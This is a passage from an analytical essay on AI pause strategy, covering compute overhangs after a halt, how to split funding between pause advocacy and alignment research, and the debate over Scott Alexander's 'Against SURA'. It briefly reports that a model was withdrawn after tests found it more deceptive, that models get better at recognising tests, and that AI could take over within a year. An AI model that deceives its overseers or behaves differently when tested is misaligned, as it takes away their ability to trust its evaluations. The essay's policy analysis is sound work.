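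A jump of this kind depends on chips continuing to improve during the halt and on governments lifting the limits quickly. Governments could avoid it by planning to raise the limits gradually. Suppose the training limit starts at the amount of compute the largest budget could buy, and chips improve as Belrose describes during a ten-year halt. If governments then let the limit double every year, it would take almost seven years to catch up with what the same budget could buy, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If they let it double every six months, it would take two and a half years. Either schedule would prevent the jump, but the limits would have to stay in force for years after the halt had officially ended. Under a fixed time limit, Finke expects developers to prepare for the expiry date, which would put officials under pressure to lift all the limits at once.

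Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, countries would race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had before the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes this as a particular concern for Plan A, under which companies build more data centres to speed up alignment research. The AI Futures Project proposes that countries destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Governments that had just stopped trusting each other would be reluctant to do this, so the proposal depends on each side being able to destroy the other's sites.

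A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that governments instead start by scrapping many existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, long enough to negotiate again. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if few other chips existed. The commenter doubts that such a project could last, since chips mostly wear out after about five years of use. Scrapping the chips would remove nearly all the overhang, but would also deprive researchers of most of the chips they use to experiment on existing models.

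Ideas are harder to scrap than chips. If governments limit only training compute, developers can use each better algorithm immediately, and capability rises during the halt. If governments limit capability, unused algorithmic improvements accumulate. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, ten years of ordinary research would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000, compared with a sixteenfold gain from chips. At a tenth of that pace, the factor would be only three. Restrictions on research would therefore do more to prevent an overhang than restrictions on chips, provided they worked.

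According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden breakthroughs that match frontier models with far less compute have been rare. The writer would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find them during a slowdown.

### Where the effort would go instead

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, does not expect limits on training to hold for more than three or four years. antra argues that companies now spend most of their money on scale because it reliably works, and few outsiders try to invent more efficient designs because they expect the leaders to get there first. A pause would cap the leaders, so many more people would think they had a chance. They would still need billions of dollars and many megawatts of power, but antra thinks they could hide that much. The threat of regulation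 would also send untracked chips to the black market. And the owner of an AI, unlike the owner of a nuclear weapon, can profit from it without revealing that it exists.

A critic replies that companies already pursue efficiency whenever it is profitable, and asks why a ban on scaling would make it more profitable. The return need not rise much, because companies will put the money they cannot spend on larger training runs to its next best use. Finke also assumes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a compute cap. But the same companies would have fewer chips for experiments, and MIRI's treaty would make their efficiency research illegal. This makes antra's argument a strong objection to a halt that limits only compute, and a weaker one to a halt that also covers research.

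Plan A tries to remove the reward for discovering new algorithms by requiring companies to publish their AI research, which would leave an inventor little lasting advantage. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the plan's regulators would decide what to allow. Kokotajlo also expects safety research to go much better when everyone can see how companies train their models. But commenters on the announcement point out that being first would still be an advantage, and that anyone could use published methods to improve models whose weights are already public. According to one of them, a member of the project has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation, not openness.

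Another commenter wants the opposite, to punish researchers for sharing advances in learning algorithms. The transformer spread because Google published it, and most later progress in language models built on it. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Secrecy about training methods would also slow alignment researchers who need to know how training shaped a model's behavior.

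### Which research gains

A halt's effect on each kind of research depends on what that research needs. The table compares a halt like MIRI's with Plan A's gradual increase and later pause.

| Research | A halt like MIRI's | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical theory** | Gains time and needs no new models | Gains time, and later help from expert-level AI |
| **Study of existing models** | Gains time, but researchers cannot retrain the largest models | Gains time, and newer models keep arriving until the pause |
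| **Testing whether methods carry over to stronger models** | Stops at the best model that exists | Continues up to the capability ceiling |
| **Alignment research by AI** | Limited to what existing models can do | The main source of progress |
| **Work that improves both safety and capability** | Mostly forbidden | Allowed within limits, if researchers publish it |
| **Human intelligence enhancement** | Could matter if the halt lasts about 40 years | Probably arrives too late |

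A halt would most clearly benefit theoretical research, because somebody might otherwise build uncontrollable AI before that research is finished. This gives theorists a reason to want a halt, but it does not show that their work will succeed. Research on existing models would benefit too, especially slow investigations that companies would otherwise abandon when the next model arrived.

The largest loss would be in work that improves safety and capability together. Belrose considers the two almost inseparable, and expects officials who must approve each project to slow safety research as drug regulators slow medicine. Human-feedback training, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. If MIRI's ban had been in force in 2017, an official would have had to decide whether to let people develop this method. Governments could reduce the harm by letting researchers do such work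 on small models in monitored data centres and share the results with inspectors first. A company could still disguise capability research as safety work, so the exemption would need the same scrutiny as the ban.

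## Dividing money and people between pause advocacy and research

Funders and people choosing careers have to commit money and time before they know whether a halt will come. They can support technical safety research or pause advocacy, which aims to persuade the public and politicians to stop or slow development. Governance work overlaps with both and involves designing rules, inspections and institutions, including those a halt would need.

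### How much money and how many people

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work. The second figure combines governance, advocacy and recruitment, so it does not show how many people campaign for a pause. He added up rough guesses about individual organisations, so the totals could easily be wrong by a third, and the field has probably grown since. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed the July letter on pacing by the day after its release, more than the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate.

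The headcount also gives a rough idea of spending. If a technical researcher costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, 600 cost $150 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, since AI companies pay many of their researchers far more and the estimate leaves out computing. Published figures are more precise, but they cover different things.

| Funder or organisation | Amount | What it covers |
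|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI's Alignment Project** | Over £27 million | All research grants so far, not a yearly budget |
| **Coefficient Giving** | About $40 million | One call for technical safety proposals in 2025, without its governance grants |
| **MIRI** | Very roughly $5–8 million a year | Mostly policy and public communication, with some research |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | At least $1 billion over a year | Health, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" |

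Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, expected to spend $40 million on research. That figure covers more kinds of research than the $12 million Transformer estimated for the year before, so the two do not show how fast its giving grew. In December 2025, MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

The largest sum has the weakest connection to safety. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also plans to commit $25 billion in the longer run to curing diseases and to AI resilience. In *AI #161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz calls health a good cause but objects that it is not the foundation's purpose. Counting the whole billion as safety funding would make the field look several times richer than it is.

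Reliable budget figures for the two best-known campaigning groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, are scarce, so any total for pause advocacy is a guess. Both groups are small compared with the research effort.

More money may be coming. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stake is worth $5 billion for every $100 billion the company is worth. If the fund spent 1% of $5 billion on alignment or advocacy, it would add $50 million, a third of the rough estimate for all technical research. But a public benefit fund can support many other things.

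### Comparing the next dollar

The usual argument for advocacy is that it is neglected. A million dollars would barely change a $150 million research field but might pay for a large part of a campaign. AI companies also fund alignment research but have little reason to pay people to stop them. Donors with no stake in those companies can therefore favor advocacy, which only independent money will support. But a cause may be neglected because it rarely succeeds, so the case for advocacy also depends on what the money would achieve.

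ControlAI's videos show how hard this is to answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Paying established creators was clearly the better way to reach people. But views don't measure political support, and very few viewers do anything afterwards. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026.

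Research has intermediate results too, such as ARC's theorem about untrained networks, and a critic can fairly say that these are as far from a safe superintelligence as YouTube views are from a treaty. Cost per result is hard to calculate for both kinds of work. MIRI asks donors to fund many experiments, each with a small chance of working, and does not offer a list of deliverables.

The best split between pause advocacy and research also depends on how much time is left. In lectures and an interview in November, Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised his estimate as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that chance repeated every year, a one-year research project would have a 67% chance of finishing in time, a three-year project 30%, and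 a five-year doctorate 13%. A treaty takes years as well, so short timelines make both advocacy and research less likely to work in time. But any slowdown would give long projects a better chance. If the yearly chance fell from a third to a tenth, the doctorate would have a 59% chance of finishing in time.

However, funders should not put everything into projects that will produce results by next summer. In *AI #194*, Zvi says there is a real chance of upheaval in 2027, but he also tells readers to be ready for things to still be mostly normal in 2029.

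People are harder to move than money. A mathematician who proves results about neural networks would use little of that skill as a campaigner, and a campaigner cannot learn the mathematics in a year. A scientist's credibility transfers to campaigning more easily. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who now writes about AI safety full time, says she came to the subject when she heard Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warn that AI would kill everyone. One speech by a famous scientist may do more for a campaign than a year of that scientist's organising, and it takes almost no time from research. Chip engineers, security experts and lawyers can avoid choosing between advocacy and research by working on the monitoring tools that a halt needs, which pose unsolved technical problems.

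### A worked example

Suppose the world spends $150 million a year on alignment research and $15 million on pause advocacy, and that each doubling of either budget does the same amount of good as the last. Let *R* be the number of percentage points by which doubling research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *A* the same for advocacy. The next dollar does more good in advocacy when

*A* / 15 > *R* / 150,

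and the best share of the whole budget for advocacy is *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Now assume some values. Doubling research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one point in any world, so *R* is 1. Doubling advocacy raises the chance of an effective halt by half a point. A halt lowers the chance of catastrophe by 50 points if the world is hard, and in an easy world it does as much harm as a 5-point rise in that chance. If *p* is the probability of a hard world, then

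*A* = 0.005 × (50*p* − 5(1 − *p*)).

All these numbers are invented. The table gives the best share for advocacy with these values, then with one of them changed.

| Probability of a hard world | Starting numbers | Advocacy four times as effective | Research achieves nothing in a hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| **20%** | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| **45%** | 9% | 28% | 15% |
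| **60%** | 12% | 36% | 26% |
| **90%** | 18% | 47% | 69% |

Advocacy currently gets 9% of the money in this example, so the next dollar should go to research if *p* is below about 45% and to advocacy if it is above. A donor who puts *p* at 60% should therefore give to advocacy until its budget has grown by about $6 million, which is the target of MIRI's fundraiser. After that, research is an equally good use of money. Even if *p* is 90%, most of the field's money should go to research, unless research is useless in a hard world, as MIRI believes. In that case, advocacy's share rises to 69%.

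So the effectiveness of advocacy matters about as much as the probability of a hard world, but almost nobody has measured how effective advocacy is. If the probability of a hard world is 20%, assuming advocacy is four times as effective raises its best share from 3% to 11%, and the next dollar is then better spent on advocacy than on research.

The example leaves out that a halt and research can raise each other's value, which would make a mixed budget look better. It also assumes that advocacy at worst wastes money if no halt follows. Scott Alexander disputes this for one kind of advocacy.

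### Alexander against stopping alone

In autumn 2026, Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about alignment must stop at once, whatever their rivals do. Zvi quotes him as saying that its supporters want worried staff to resign even if they work on alignment, and that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

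Alexander uses "Plan A" for every plan for a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else. His Plan A includes both MIRI's halt, Plan S, and the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, so the names "global pause" and "fallback" are less confusing. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) sets out the fallback in steps. Companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

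Alexander prefers a global pause and thinks people should work for it. But he expects it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on the fallback. If the most careful companies stop and their most worried staff leave, careless companies will be in the lead when the fallback is needed. He also thinks a global pause would become less likely if companies stopped unilaterally.

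His argument can be put in one line. Let *q* be the chance of a global pause, *H* the chance of surviving if there is one, and *F* the chance of surviving on the fallback. A campaign that raises *q* by a small amount *a* and lowers *F* by a small amount *b* is worthwhile when

*a* × (*H* − *F*) > *b* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 10% and *H* is 90%. Someone who puts *F* at 75% should accept losing at most 0.17 points on the fallback for each point the campaign adds to the chance of a pause. Someone who puts *F* at 10% should accept losing up to 0.89 points, over five times as much. So people who agree about a campaign's effects may still disagree about whether to run it, because they have different estimates of the fallback.

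Alexander puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, and the chance that a really good version of the fallback works at 90% or more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to alignment from a lead of 6 to 12 months. If the chance of success is the same at every moment, as in the earlier calculation of how research and a halt interact, a one-year lead gives a 90% chance only if researchers would take about five months on average. With a one-month lead, they would have to average less than two weeks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month.

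Alexander could answer that AI systems will do the research very quickly. In an earlier forum comment, he asked whether alignment would remain unsolved after 10,000 copies of a future model had worked on it for what would feel to them like a century, rather than whether it is easy or hard. That framing is reasonable, and it makes his 90% more a forecast about AI labour than about alignment. Mowshowitz noted in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is a discouraging early sign, though a later model might do better.

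### The replies

Mowshowitz agrees with more of *Against SURA* than the tone of his reply suggests. He accepts that a global pause is best but unlikely and that the fallback accounts for many of the good outcomes, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world should prepare both, but not that each person or group must, since some can push for a pause while others prepare the fallback.

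He disagrees with Alexander about the effect of small changes. The fallback would suffer if every careful company and researcher stopped, but nobody faces that choice. Another resignation or speech might also help the fallback by making the companies more worried, and he is unsure whether it would help or hurt overall. He also denies any consensus for stopping unilaterally among people worried about AI, and says the strict version of that view is rare. If he is right, Alexander is arguing against a small group, and the harm Alexander fears is further off.

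Mowshowitz does not share Alexander's confidence in the fallback either. He thinks companies might fail to carry out good alignment plans, or might align their systems and then hand them control in a way that still ends badly. He considers a 90% chance of doom a reasonable view, though not his own. He also thinks it is morally wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if someone else would otherwise build it, though he accepts that a person might still decide to do it after weighing the downsides.

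Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gives the most practical reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He says Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version he considers better, a company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps running smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and invites others to help improve the definition. Its staff move to alignment and products. If nobody else pauses, it resumes.

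This conditional pause largely avoids Alexander's objection, because the careful company loses only weeks or months of its lead and keeps its people. Alexander might ask why the company should not just promise to pause if its rivals do. Irving replies that such a promise is harder to act on, because managers would have to judge rivals' intentions from ambiguous signs, and companies rarely act on such evidence. If the company stops first, everyone can see it. OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence about whether rivals would follow, because OpenAI presented it as security work and did not invite them to join.

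Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback. He considers it functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want their side to win, since in both the good side must build powerful AI first. He borrows a test from Alexander's own older essays, in which Alexander praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas racing works equally well for both. The objection is strong if every company believes it is the careful one, and several do.

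Alexander, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answers that he does want bargains. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Without a pause among them, the fallback is just the race.

### Whether safety researchers should leave AI companies

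Alexander's reason for staying is that somebody has to be inside the companies. In the earlier forum comment, he wrote that companies already hold budget meetings about how much to give their alignment teams, and that people inside can influence those decisions. Insiders also have access to the strongest models, which outsiders rarely get. If they leave, their replacements may care less.

Mowshowitz replies that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously help. Jacob Coxon's case supports him. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, he made international news, which an internal memo would not have done. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of wanting to profit either way. The fiftieth resignation will not get the same attention, though, and the loss to the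 alignment team does not shrink in the same way. A few public departures, especially by senior people, could therefore do more good than a mass exodus.

Whether someone should quit also depends on their role. Someone who makes models more capable speeds up the race by staying, and the usual excuse, that another person would do the job anyway, is weakest for the most talented. Someone who finds a model's hidden failures doesn't slow the race by staying, but may produce the evidence that would justify a halt. Alexander attacks the demand that both should quit, which is hard to defend for the second person unless their research mainly serves to reassure people.

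Leaving is also more useful if the person can speak freely afterwards. Anthropic used to put non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. In a statement that appears in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, the company said that this conflicted with its mission, that it was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. It added that staff had never risked losing vested equity for criticism. This removes the most obvious obstacle at Anthropic, though former employees still have to trust the company's judgment about which concerns count as safety concerns.

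### Whether advocacy costs researchers access or trust

Researchers who need access to a company's models or a government's trust have a reason to stay quiet about a pause. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Hastings-Woodhouse left UK AISI after a year in communications so that she could speak freely. Her job was to speak for a public body, so some limit on what she could say was to be expected.

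Irving's essay suggests the opposite. He holds a senior post at the same institute, whose alignment fund takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he publicly defended the idea that one of those companies should stop training. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and argues for building the means to restrain it. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano called for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up, and that he put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies go as fast as they can.

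These people are well known, and an employer or partner would find it awkward to punish them, so a junior researcher can infer little from their freedom. Outside evaluators are in the most delicate position. OpenAI chose whom to invite to study the Hugging Face attack and agreed the scope of the investigation with them. An evaluator who expected to lose the next invitation could soften a report without anyone noticing, whether or not they had ever mentioned a pause. A legal right of access would solve this better than evaluators staying silent about a pause.

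Researchers can also lose trust through what other advocates do. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI quickly condemned the attack and all violence. A movement that says everyone may die will attract a few people who take that as permission for violence, and officials may then avoid anyone who uses the same language. Advocates can reduce the danger by condemning violence quickly, but they can't control who reads their warnings.

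### Whether research gives cover to racing

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked Anthropic what kind of company it is. His criticisms included its $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the end of its promise to pause, and a remark by its head of public policy that "you can't do safety from second place". Funding more of a company's safety work could speed up the AI race if that work reassures regulators, attracts idealistic staff and justifies staying in front.

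Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own. Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law and export controls on chips, filtered biological information aggressively, held back its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot and does not suspect a nefarious scheme behind any of them, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that the strategy might be best if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

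If alignment is hard, Anthropic's research is most harmful if it makes people believe a dangerous system is safe, and most useful if it can stop one. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive, so safety work does sometimes block a product. The research most likely to serve as cover for a dangerous system is a clean test result, which a company can quote to a legislator, and which means less as models get better at recognising tests. No company can cite ARC's theorems as proof that its current model is safe, so they give no cover. Donors who worry about cover can therefore still fund research, favouring theory or tests that are designed to find danger and that people outside the companies run and publish.

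### Whether funders' ties shape their grants

The funders closest to AI companies have the clearest conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund a campaign to shut the company down. Alignment research doesn't threaten the companies that help fund the UK's Alignment Project, and some of it improves their products.

Coefficient Giving's ties are less direct. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky left to work at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. A funder in that position might avoid pause advocacy to protect friends or investments, or because it judges campaigns ineffective, as many people without such ties do. An outsider could not tell which from its grants alone and would need to see its reasons for turning applicants down.

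Jaan Tallinn is the best counterexample. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised in its 2025 fundraiser, and MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development that would include Anthropic's work.

The conflict will grow as Anthropic's staff become rich enough to be major donors. Many of them care about AI safety, and some may be more willing than any foundation to fund unusual research. But people who spent years at a company usually think its approach is sensible, and they can sincerely believe this even after selling all their shares. Pause advocates would do well not to depend on these donors. The obvious alternative is small donations from the public, which campaigns can raise more easily than mathematicians can. ControlAI would benefit far more from its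 millions of viewers if a few thousand of them gave every month.
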